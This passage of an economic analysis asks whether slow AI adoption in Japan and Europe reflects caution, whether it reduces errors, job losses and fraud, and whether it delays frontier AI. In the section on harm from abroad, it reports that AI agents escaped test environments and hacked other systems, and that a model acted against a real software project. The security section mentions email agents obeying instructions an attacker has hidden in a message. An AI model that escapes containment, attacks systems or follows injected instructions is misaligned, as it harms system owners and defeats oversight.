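| Data protection and privacy | 7.95% | 9.31% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.51% | 8.12% |
| Cost | 5.67% | 5.51% |
| Ethical considerations | 3.45% | 3.36% |
| Not useful | 2.09% | 1.55% |

If about 70% of the medium-sized firms that considered AI but did not adopt it cited expertise as a reason, and the firms citing it make up 10.51% of all medium-sized firms, then only about 15% of medium-sized firms had considered AI and decided against it. Only a fifth of EU firms used AI in 2025, so most of those that did not use it had probably never considered it. Eurostat's list of reasons does not cover these firms, which are better described as slow than cautious.

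Complaints about a barrier are also a poor guide to where it does the most damage. Markeviciute notes that medium-sized firms in Denmark were the most likely in the EU to mention a lack of expertise, at 15.44%, although Denmark leads the EU in adoption. Danish firms may notice the shortage because they are trying to do more with AI.

Skills shortages also appear in other European evidence. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries. Around 70% reported some use of AI in 2025, but only 7% called their use significant. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* argues that scarce capital and skills explain more of Europe's lag than the AI Act does, and notes that about three quarters of the world's venture capital for AI in 2025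 went to American firms. Scarce venture capital explains Europe's small number of AI start-ups better than it explains slow adoption by existing businesses. The argument about skills is stronger, because firms themselves name skills as their main obstacle.

### What accounts for the gap between Europe and the United States

The reasons people give for their behaviour are not always the real ones. Bick and colleagues instead examined how much of the gap in workplace use of generative AI between the United States and six European countries comes from differences in the workforce. Price is unlikely to explain the gap, since ChatGPT costs about the same in the United States and Europe and has a free version.

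Their method, an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose half of American workers have office jobs, and 60% of office workers use AI, compared with 20% of other workers. The American rate is then 40%. In another country, only 30% of workers have office jobs, and 50% of office workers and 15% of the others use AI, so its rate is 25.5%, leaving a gap of 14.5 points.

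To see how much of it comes from the mix of jobs, keep the other country's jobs but apply the American rates of use. The result is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32%. The mix of jobs therefore accounts for 40 − 32 = 8 points, or 55% of the gap. The remaining 6.5 points arise because people in the same kind of job use AI less. In general,

explained part = (the country's workforce mix − the American mix) × American rates of use.

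Bick and colleagues adjusted for education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size together. The average gap with the United States in AI use among employees was 10.9 points, and these characteristics explained 6.1 of them, or about 55%. Occupation, industry and firm size made up two thirds of the explained part. In Sweden, the six characteristics explained the whole gap. But British workers would use AI even less if Britain had the American mix of people and jobs.

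So a good part of Europe's lag has little to do with attitudes to AI. A country with fewer programmers and more small firms will have a lower adoption rate even if every worker uses AI as much as an American in the same job.

When they also added whether workers said their employer encouraged them to use AI, the calculation accounted for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries and 67% in the UK. Among workers who had received neither AI tools nor training from their employer, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it and 10% if not.

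This does not establish that encouragement causes use. Managers may promote AI after noticing that their staff already like it, and a keen user is more likely to remember an encouraging email. Some other trait of the firm could also cause both. Bick and colleagues found that firms that reward good performance are more likely to encourage AI and to provide it, but they leave open whether this management style is the cause or whether it and the support for AI share a deeper cause. The first part of the calculation has a similar weakness, because people who would have used AI anyway may choose the jobs and firms where it is common.

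Even if encouragement did cause use, the result would not settle whether Europe is cautious. A manager in Milan may say nothing about AI for fear that client data will leak, or because the subject has never come up. The survey would record both as a lack of encouragement. Employees' reasons for not using AI somewhat favour the second explanation, since Europeans were more likely than Americans to say that they had not heard of it or that it was not useful for their job.

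Bick and colleagues did not survey Japan, but a similar explanation seems plausible there. More than a quarter of the Japanese managers in the ministry's survey reported no organised effort to use generative AI. Many Japanese workers therefore probably hear little about it from their employers.

### Use without the employer's support

Some employees use AI at work even when their employer doesn't encourage it, or bans it. Bick and colleagues found that 10% of workers who got no encouragement, tools or training from their employer used it anyway. About 44% of American employees got none of this support, compared with 70% in Italy. If 10% of them used AI in both countries, these unsupported users would make up roughly a tenth of AI users at work in the United States and more than a quarter in Italy. The country with lower adoption would then have a larger share of AI use that employers do nothing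 to guide. Bick and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey of German employees, in which those whose firm hadn't formally introduced AI programs were still a little more than half as likely to use them as those whose firm had.

Japan appears to have a good deal of informal generative AI use. In the ministry's survey, about 412 Japanese firms used generative AI but only 326 had an organised effort to do so, so at least a fifth of the firms using it had none. The same calculation for the American sample gives about 1%. JIPDEC's lower figures for Japanese firms exclude informal use because its survey covered only AI that the company had adopted as standard, not tools that employees had signed up for themselves.

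None of this is direct evidence that people broke rules. Using AI without encouragement is different from using it despite a ban, and the surveys had no question for workers about ignoring bans. In the ministry's American and Chinese samples, the number of firms using generative AI equals the number that had not banned it, which is consistent with every ban working. But managers supplied those answers, and an employee who uses a banned chatbot has good reason not to tell them.

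Hidden use can make an employer look more careful than it is. Suppose a law firm bans chatbots and five of its forty staff use them on their own phones. The firm reports an adoption rate of zero, but it can't check chatbot-written drafts for errors or control where its clients' documents go.

### What governments want

None of the four governments has decided to go slowly, so low adoption doesn't reflect caution at the national level either. Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, which took full effect that September. The official summary, printed in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), gives two reasons for the law: Japan is behind in developing and using AI, and many of its people are uneasy about it. The law set up a headquarters of all cabinet ministers, led by the prime minister, and required a national plan. It provides for guidance,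 advice and information for businesses, and gives them a duty to cooperate with government measures. The resulting plan calls for thorough use of AI in national and local government.

The Japanese government takes the risks seriously, and "trustworthy AI" is the plan's central idea. But the government sees trust as a way to increase use, and the white paper argues that trust could also become a selling point for Japanese products abroad.

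The EU has the strongest claim to a cautious policy because the AI Act places stricter rules on high-risk uses. However, those rules apply only to certain uses and do not set how fast the whole economy adopts AI. Markeviciute describes policymakers seeking to get more European businesses to use AI while simplifying the rules on AI and data protection. If legal uncertainty is keeping some firms from using AI, the EU's institutions regard that as a problem to fix.

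China and the United States favour speed more openly. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, China's State Council aimed for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described slow adoption as a bottleneck, especially in large, established organisations, and proposed places where companies could test AI under lighter rules. China also has binding rules on generative AI, so a government can push for rapid adoption and still restrict what the technology does.

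Japan's slower pace therefore arose despite government policy, and it is not tied to evidence of harm, unlike Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. If Japanese workers learned to use chatbots next year, adoption could rise quickly even if the tools had become no safer.

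## Whether slower adopters suffer less harm

Low use of AI can prevent harm even when it isn't a deliberate precaution. A clerk who never learned to use a chatbot won't paste a client's file into one. So although caution explains little of Japan's slow pace, the country might still have fewer AI errors, leaks and lost jobs than the United States. The best data concern jobs for young workers, and they don't show that countries that use less AI avoid losses. A country's own use of AI affects the harm it suffers from foreign fraud and cyberattacks mainly by changing how well it can defend itself.

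### Errors and data leaks

Whether AI adds errors at work depends on how well people did the same task without it:

extra errors = tasks done with AI × (error rate with AI − error rate without AI)

Suppose the Osaka housing office sends 2,000 letters a year, and clerks writing them without a chatbot would get 1% wrong, or 20 letters. If the office drafts them with a chatbot and 2% go out with a mistake, 40 letters are wrong, and giving up the chatbot would spare 20 families a wrong letter. If the clerks check the drafts well and only 0.5% go out wrong, the chatbot prevents 10 mistakes a year, and an office that avoids it does more harm.

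Few such mistakes appear in national statistics. An office that notices a wrong deadline corrects it without reporting it, often without knowing whether a person or a chatbot made the error.

Data leaks are a simpler case, because chatbots seldom prevent leaks that employees would otherwise have caused. Less use should mean fewer leaks if safeguards are equal, but Japan's are weaker. According to the communications ministry, about 80% of Japanese firms did not report stopping AI providers from training on their inputs, compared with 68% of American firms. The gap in near-daily use is larger, at 18% of people in Japan and 36% in the United States. If exposure to leaks is proportional to both percentages, Japan's is (0.18 × 0.80) ÷ (0.36 × 0.68) = 0.59 of the American level, or about 40% lower. This estimate is crude, because it combines managers' answers with those of private individuals and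 assumes that all unprotected firms are equally likely to leak data. But it suggests that Japan's weaker safeguards cancel only part of the benefit of lower use.

### Loss of skill

The evidence on skill comes from experiments on individuals. Japan's communications ministry, 総務省, describes two in its 2026 white paper. In one, researchers at the University of Regensburg in Germany gave some students an AI tool for developing ideas and had experts judge the results. The students with the tool had better ideas in less time and felt more involved in the work.

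Researchers at the MIT Media Lab recorded people's brain activity while they wrote three essays using a chatbot, a search engine or no tool. The chatbot users showed weaker connections between brain regions, were worse at quoting what they had just written, and felt the least ownership of their essays. For a fourth essay, the chatbot users wrote without a tool, and the people who had written without one used the chatbot. Those who had started without a tool remembered more.

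The order therefore seems to matter, which supports delaying chatbots in schools more than it supports keeping them from experienced staff. But neither experiment compared countries, and weaker brain connectivity while writing an essay is not the same as a lasting loss of skill. Shinichi Yamaguchi, a researcher the ministry interviewed, expects that people may become less capable alone but more capable with AI. If so, people in a country that adopts AI more slowly will keep more of their ability to work alone but gain less ability to work with AI. Whether that country is better off depends on how often its people have to manage without AI.

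### Jobs for young workers

Economists have much better data on employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by "exposure", meaning how far a language model could take over their tasks, and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring.

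The 19% shortfall compares young people's employment in two groups of occupations, so it isn't the share of their jobs that AI destroyed. A graduate who takes a warehouse job instead of becoming a programmer lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. If both groups start with 100 workers and 10 move from the first to the second, the totals become 90 and 110, and the same method gives a shortfall of 18% even though everyone is still employed. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, although it grew by as much as 11% in older age groups.

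Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. Some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, it shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against high borrowing costs as the cause. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. How people use AI may therefore matter as much as how much they use it, and a country's adoption rate doesn't show how they use it.

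*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in France, where fewer people use AI at work than in the United States. They wrote the study for the Banque de France, the central bank, with researchers at the business school HEC Paris. It covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop in the most exposed occupations at about 75,000 permanent hires a year.

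But young people also left permanent jobs less often, with departures falling by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. Relative to the least exposed occupations, hires in the most exposed fell by about 22% and departures by about 18%. These falls largely offset each other, which helps explain why Bergeaud and colleagues saw no discernible fall in the total number of employees. People looking for their first job find fewer openings, even though those who already have a job are fairly safe.

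The French researchers also had survey data on which firms actually use AI, which allowed a more direct test of whether using it reduces employment. Total employment at firms that reported intensive use did not differ significantly from total employment at other firms, though these totals could hide a shift from younger to older staff.

*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) uses Statistics Canada's monthly household survey. From November 2022 to December 2025, employment grew by about 5% among employees aged 15 to 29 and by 10% among those aged 30 to 49. Among young people, employment growth was not significantly slower in the jobs AI seemed most likely to replace than in other jobs. Programming may be an exception, since the number of programmers under 30 stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 grew. A later Statistics Canada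 study also found little evidence that AI was to blame for weak youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people were having more trouble getting work in occupations highly exposed to AI, but it measured the rise in unemployment risk from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

Of the labour figures, a Canadian one comes closest to showing that less use of AI means less harm. Mehdi and Frenette report that the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services doubled from 6% to 12% between 2023–24 and 2024–25, and that about 6% of the users in each period had cut jobs because of it. So the share of all businesses that cut jobs because of AI rose from roughly 0.4% to 0.7%. But nobody knows how many workers those firms let go, and the calculation leaves out jobs that AI created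 or destroyed at other firms.

Norway is the clearest counterexample. In 2025, 35% of its workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe and well above the EU average of 15%, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). Researchers there used three methods to compare young people in more and less exposed occupations before and after AI became widely accessible, and found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable.

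| Country | Young workers studied | Result in the jobs most exposed to AI | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ages 22–25, to June 2026 | Employment 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with less exposed jobs | 43% of workers used generative AI for their job, early 2026 |
| France | Ages 21–29, to March 2026 | Permanent hires down 28%, against 7.5% in the least exposed jobs | Among the three lowest of seven countries for generative AI at work, early 2026 |
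| Canada | Ages 15–29, to December 2025 | No significant difference from other jobs | 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services, 2024–25 |
| Norway | Young workers before and after AI became widely accessible | No evidence of particular vulnerability | 35% of workers used generative AI, 2025 |

Young workers seem to have fared better in Norway than in France, even though Norway uses generative AI more. The studies differ too much in ages, dates and measures to rank the two countries properly, but they show no advantage for France, the slower adopter. Other European evidence is just as mixed. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young Swedes are struggling to get jobs in fields related to AI while employment of older workers rises, but links the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. The ECB (2026)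 found that employment of young workers had begun to fall, yet unemployment among 25- to 29-year-olds was 9.0% in early 2026, almost the same as the 8.9% of three years earlier. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from France's finance ministry, describes the net effect on jobs as still uncertain.

Most of these studies couldn't have detected a benefit of slow adoption, because they compare occupations within one country by how exposed they are, meaning how much of their work AI could do. An occupation can be highly exposed in a country where hardly anyone uses AI. And if AI reduced hiring equally in exposed and unexposed occupations across a country, the comparison would show no effect.

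AI adoption in one country can also cause job losses in another. Translators are among the most exposed workers in the French study, and a translator in Nagoya who works for American publishers could lose those clients to AI even if no Japanese company adopted it.

### Harm from abroad

The number of fraud victims in a country equals the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Fraudsters will keep trying however little the country uses generative AI, so low use can affect only the share that succeed, which it might raise or lower.

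A slower adopter may even become a more attractive target. Clumsy Japanese, Finnish or Hungarian used to give many foreign fraudsters away, and language models remove that clue. Countries whose language once protected them well could see the biggest increase in convincing fraud, whatever their own adoption rate.

This is hard to check against crime figures because there is little systematic data on AI-assisted crime. Police in Japan or the EU can count victims and add up losses, but victims seldom know whether a person or a model wrote the message that deceived them. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices made with AI, present the same problem. A pensioner who hears her grandson asking for money may never learn whether the voice was a recording, an actor or an AI clone. If fraud losses rose by 30% in a year, AI might have caused all of the increase or none of it, because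 gangs also change their methods and victims become more willing to report. Total fraud losses therefore can't show whether low-adoption countries suffer more or less from AI-assisted crime.

Harm from abroad can happen without a criminal. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a separate test in July 2026 in which a model with internet access acted against a real software project. The institute says that no harm resulted. Being online is enough to expose people to such agents, even if they don't use AI. A low adoption rate in Japan would therefore not protect a Japanese server from such an agent. An attack on that server would not count as leakage either, because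 Japan's slow adoption did not cause the test.

### Whether low use weakens defence

The best reason to think that low use of AI leaves a country more exposed is that AI could help attackers exploit software flaws faster. When a software company publishes a fix for a flaw, attackers can study it and target anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppose a hospital takes 20 days to install updates and attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a flaw, so the hospital was safe with 10 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the hospital is open to attack for 15 days, even though it installs updates as quickly as before. Japan's draft second AI plan calls for using AI to find and fix flaws for a similar reason.

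People who can run defensive tools are scarce in Japan. In JIPDEC's survey, fewer firms reported this shortage after introducing AI than before. Experience seems to help, although firms that already had good technical staff may simply find AI easier to introduce. A slower adopter also needs a supplier, often a foreign one, that will sell it these tools.

Yet much of defence doesn't depend on how many people use AI. If a company in California uses AI to find a software flaw and publishes a fix, a firm in Osaka gets it by installing the update. In Hirshleifer's terms, finding the flaw is a best-shot problem, while installing the fix is closer to a weakest-link problem inside each organisation, since one forgotten server can let an attacker in. A country could have few chatbot users and excellent security teams, or the reverse.

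Using AI also gives attackers new ways into a company. An agent that reads a company's email and can send files may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. A company without agents doesn't have this weakness. More AI use may therefore make a company safer if it's by the security team and less safe if it's by the sales department, and the national adoption rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

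Experience with chatbots may not help people much to spot fakes. Regular users might recognise a certain style of writing, but the models improve, and a cloned voice on a bad phone line leaves few clues. Hanging up and calling the bank on its published number works against both human and AI fraudsters, and requires no experience with chatbots. People in a country with low use can also be aware of the danger, as most of the ministry's Japanese respondents already saw realistic fakes as a risk.

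If AI helps attackers more than defenders, slower adopters share the losses without the benefits of using it. If it helps defenders more, slower adopters lose out only to the extent that their banks, hospitals and software suppliers are also slow to adopt it.

### Incident counts

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws its cases from news reports, so comparisons between countries depend on what journalists cover as well as on what goes wrong. Where few people use AI, fewer reporters may follow it, and an error at a Japanese town hall is less likely to reach the international press than one in New York. The opposite bias is also possible, because a failure may be bigger news where AI is still new.

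The choice of denominator matters too. The numbers in this table are invented, and count only harm from local use.

| | Faster adopter | Slower adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100 million | 100 million |
| People who use AI | 50 million | 20 million |
| Incidents | 500 | 300 |
| Incidents per million users | 10 | 15 |
| Incidents per million residents | 5 | 3 |
| Share of incidents that the press reports | 40% | 20% |
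| Reported incidents per million users | 4 | 3 |
| Reported incidents per million residents | 2 | 0.6 |

The slower adopter has more incidents per user, meaning that people there use AI less safely, perhaps because its firms have fewer safeguards. But it has fewer incidents per resident, which is the relevant rate for judging whether low use protects a country because it measures how much harm the population suffers.

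The press coverage makes the slower adopter look more than three times as safe per resident, when it is less than twice as safe. It also reverses the per-user ranking, making the country with more careless users look more careful.

Harm from abroad doesn't belong in a rate per user. If foreign fraudsters hit 200 people in each country, dividing by users gives 4 per million in the faster adopter and 10 in the slower one, although residents of both face the same risk. Database compilers also have to decide where such an incident happened. When a gang in one country uses an American model to defraud a pensioner in Japan, they could assign the case to any of the three countries.

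To compare countries reliably, researchers would record the countries of the developer, the user and the victim separately. They would count the same harms in each country without relying on the news, for example by surveying random samples of people and firms about their losses. They would also measure how much people use AI rather than how exposed their occupations are to it, and subtract the errors people would have made without it.

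Even then, the countries would differ in ways that affect both use and harm. CEPS's *AI Economy Institute (AIEI) Program* will address part of this problem for jobs. It will use European payroll records from 2021 to 2025 to compare young workers directly with those in the United States and to examine whether European labour institutions soften AI's effect on jobs. Another option is to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that adopters already differ from other firms and that measures of use are poor. For workplace errors, a government could introduce a tool in some offices a year before others, choose the order by lottery, and count the letters containing errors in both groups.

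## Whether lower demand in one country slows frontier AI

Low use in one country could make the whole world safer if it left frontier developers with less money for their next models. Customers and investors fund the computing power that researchers need to test ideas and train new models, some of which may be dangerous. For Japan, the effect seems small. By a simple estimate, low use there would delay frontier AI by a few days to a few weeks, and most of the factors the estimate omits would shorten the delay.

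### How much demand comes from one country

The most detailed country figures come from the Economic Index of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Wanyoike (2026), in *Where people use Claude AI the most*, gives the index's 2025 shares of worldwide activity on Claude.ai, the service for individual users: 21.6% for the United States, 7.2% for India, and 3.7% each for Japan, Brazil and South Korea. These shares change quickly, and Anthropic put India's at 5.8% in a sample of about a million conversations from November 2025.

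Free and paid use count equally in these figures, so they are a poor guide to revenue. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). American customers therefore supplied about two thirds of the revenue but accounted for little more than a fifth of the use.

Japan's share of Anthropic's revenue has to be estimated. It was about 1.6% if Japanese use earned as much per conversation as the average outside the United States, and 11.4% if it earned as much as American use. The higher figure is hard to believe because it would be a third of Anthropic's revenue from abroad, so the true share is probably nearer the lower one. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, reports that about 11,900 large customers brought in 74% of revenue in the year to September 2026.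 Revenue thus depends mainly on how deeply big firms use AI, and few big firms in Japan have rebuilt their work around it.

Japan accounts for roughly 3% of ChatGPT's users at most. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. In the communications ministry's survey, about 38% of Japanese people aged 15 to 69, or roughly 31 million people, used some generative AI service weekly. The 3% is a ceiling because some of them use other services instead, and the survey's online panel probably overstates use. Japan's share of OpenAI's revenue could still be higher than its share of users, because Japanese customers can afford more than the average user worldwide.

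Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, but Google can pay for its models with advertising revenue even if demand for Gemini is weak. Weak demand in Japan alone would matter even less.

### The delay formula

Suppose a developer's revenue multiplies by G every year. One country supplies a share s of it, then buys a fraction x less. Revenue falls to 1 − sx of what it would have been, and the developer needs t years of growth to make up the loss:

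(1 − sx) × Gᵗ = 1, so t = ln(1/(1 − sx)) / ln(G).

If spending on new models follows revenue, each later model arrives t years late. With s = 5%, x = 30% and G = 3, the developer loses 1.5% of its revenue and falls about 5 days behind. With s = 20%, it loses 6% and falls about three weeks behind. The delay doesn't build up, because revenue keeps growing at the same rate from a slightly lower level.

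Japan's 3.7% already reflects its low use. People in Japan are half as likely as people in the United States to use generative AI almost every day. If Japan closed that gap and spent twice as much on Claude, Anthropic's revenue would be 3.7% higher. The delay from Japan's low use is therefore ln(1.037)/ln(G) years, or 12 days if revenue triples each year.

Revenue has recently grown faster than that. According to Sacra, Anthropic's rose by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, a rate that compounds to 4.6-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year, slowing to sevenfold after July 2025, and that OpenAI's was growing 3.4-fold. Such rates can't last, so the table also has a column for slow growth.

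| Japan's share of revenue | Revenue grows 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (average foreign revenue per conversation) | 14 days | 5 days | 4 days |
| 3.7% (same as its share of use) | 33 days | 12 days | 9 days |
| 11.4% (American revenue per conversation) | 97 days | 36 days | 26 days |

A delay of three months requires both an implausibly high Japanese share and a sharp slowdown in the industry.

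### Investors and scarce computing power

The formula assumes that developers spend what they earn, but according to Sacra's figures, Anthropic spent $1.72 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Investors covered the difference. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts the company's 2025 operating loss at more than $8 billion. So a few per cent less revenue would hardly have changed what Anthropic could buy.

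The link between customers and computing power has since become closer. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent 57 cents on computing and infrastructure per dollar of revenue, and its operations brought in more cash than they used. But it had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. At the third quarter's pace, Japan's shortfall of 3.7% of revenue would be about $2.5 billion a year, less than 2% of that reserve. Because investors' money can cover such a shortfall, the formula's estimate is too high, unless investors take weak sales in Japan as a sign that other countries will lose interest too.

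When computing power is scarce, lower demand in one country could even speed up frontier AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year and that the industry still wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand. Suppose a developer has more customers than it can serve, and uses 60 units of computing power for customers and 40 for research. If low use in Japan frees 2 units, the developer can sell them to customers elsewhere and lose no revenue, or give them to its researchers, who would then have 5% more computing power.

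A formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests what the researchers would gain. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes it,

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

With 5% more computing power and the same staff, progress speeds up by 1.05^0.45 − 1, or about 2%. That saves 8 days a year, so low use in Japan would make the next model arrive sooner. The split of computing power between customers and research in this example is invented, and developers seldom publish theirs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how companies allocate computing power, which would help show where spare capacity goes.

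Developers can also respond to high demand by renting more chips at a higher price. Anthropic told investors that its profit margin fell in the third quarter mainly because it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power. A customer whose requests run on such chips brings in little profit, so losing that customer takes little money from research.

Chips that Japanese firms don't rent for their own AI projects may reach frontier developers too. Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers probably hold less than half of the world's AI computing power, so there are many other users they could outbid. Chips will shift to them this way only while computing power is scarce. If data centre capacity grows faster than demand, the capacity Japan leaves unused may stand idle, and the lost revenue will matter more.

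### Progress that doesn't come from more chips

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models, has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had generally assumed. The company has not published how much each new method contributed (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026).

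Better algorithms shorten the delay because developers can compensate for missing chips by using the rest more efficiently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the computing power. If computing power also triples each year, effective computing power grows 18-fold annually, and the 12-day delay calculated for Japan falls to ln(1.037)/ln(18) years, or less than 5 days.

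This calculation leaves out the computing power researchers need to test better methods. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI adds that some advances show their full benefit only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for large models by a factor of 10 to 50.

How much research depends on computing power is also in dispute. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the independent group METR found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's part below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing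 power too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the question. If Tadepalli is right, losing revenue would slow a developer's progress more than METR's account suggests.

The delay might also be longer because, in Greenblatt's formula, the speed of progress depends on how much computing power researchers have, so a permanent shortfall adds to the delay every year. If Japan's low use leaves Anthropic with 3.6% less research computing power than it would otherwise have, progress is 1.6% slower, and the delay grows by about 6 days a year, reaching about a month after five years.

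Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a different result. In their model, growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is proportional to growth in computing power, partly because spending on computing power also leads to better algorithms. If one country always buys less, there is less computing power, but it grows just as fast afterwards, so the delay happens only once. Neither model has been tested well enough to rule out the other, but for Japan alone their results differ by only a few weeks over several years.

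Even a real delay lowers frontier risk only if people use the time to make AI safer. Government institutes and universities could spend an extra 12 days testing safety methods. Safety teams inside the developers may gain nothing, because the same delayed revenue funds their work. A delay that affects every developer equally also doesn't change the race between them.

### Several large markets at once

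The effect is larger if many countries hold back together. The table applies the delay formula to Anthropic, using its 2025 revenue split and assuming revenue triples each year.

| Who buys less | Revenue lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every country except the United States, by 30% | 10% | 5 weeks |
| The United States alone, by 30% | 20% | 10–11 weeks |
| Every country, by 30% | 30% | 4 months |
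| Every country except the United States stops buying | 33% | 4–5 months |

American customers bring in about twice as much revenue for Anthropic as all its other customers combined. Slower adoption would therefore have to happen mainly in the United States to slow frontier AI through lost sales. Even with no sales abroad, Anthropic would reach the same revenue less than half a year later than it otherwise would.

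The formula's estimate may be too low for cuts this large. Spare capacity is harder to resell when most buyers are cutting back, just as carbon leakage shrinks when more countries limit emissions. Developers have also promised to spend money they haven't yet earned. Sacra reports that Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895 billion for computing power and related leases, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. The amount due in those 12 months is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. A 30% fall in sales would use up Anthropic's reserves much faster and could frighten the investors who finance the rest of its spending.

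No group of governments is planning anything of the kind. A government that wanted to slow frontier AI could limit research directly. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition that laws or voluntary commitments could use to restrict the computing power companies spend on making AI more capable. By Greenblatt's formula, halving research computing power would slow progress by 27% (1 − 0.5^0.45). Developers would lose about 14 weeks of progress a year, compared with less than a week from Japan's low use. But the countries best placed to impose such a limit are those where the developers work.

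### Countries that supply the chips and the money

Japan and the Netherlands have much more influence over frontier AI as suppliers than as customers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Japanese companies supply most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that those machines expose. They also supply silicon wafers and a lot of chipmaking equipment. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea need these products to make the processors that American developers use.

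If a shortage of equipment caused developers' computing power to double each year instead of triple, they would have four times their original computing power after two years instead of nine times. This would put them ln(9/4)/ln(3) = 0.74 years behind, or about nine months, compared with 12 days from Japan's low use of Claude.

How soon stopping sales would affect chip supply depends on the product. A chip factory can keep running with the lithography machines it already has, so stopping sales of new ones mainly prevents expansion, and the effect could take a year or more to appear. Photoresist is a consumable with a limited shelf life, so a factory that lost its supply would have to cut production once its stocks ran out.

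Using this influence to slow AI would be costly and might not work for long. In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened export licensing for photoresist and two other chemicals that South Korean chip and display makers needed. The South Korean companies kept their factories running and looked for other suppliers, including some at home. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A full embargo would have done more damage, but also given customers a stronger reason to replace Japanese suppliers for good. ASML's machines would be much harder to replace, but they contain important American parts, so the Dutch government doesn't control the supply alone. The United States and its allies have already restricted sales of such equipment to China. This shows that governments can use this kind of control, though they did so to hold back a rival rather than to slow AI everywhere.

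Japan also has little reason to use its suppliers to slow AI development, since they gain from faster development wherever the customers are, even if Japanese office workers never use chatbots.

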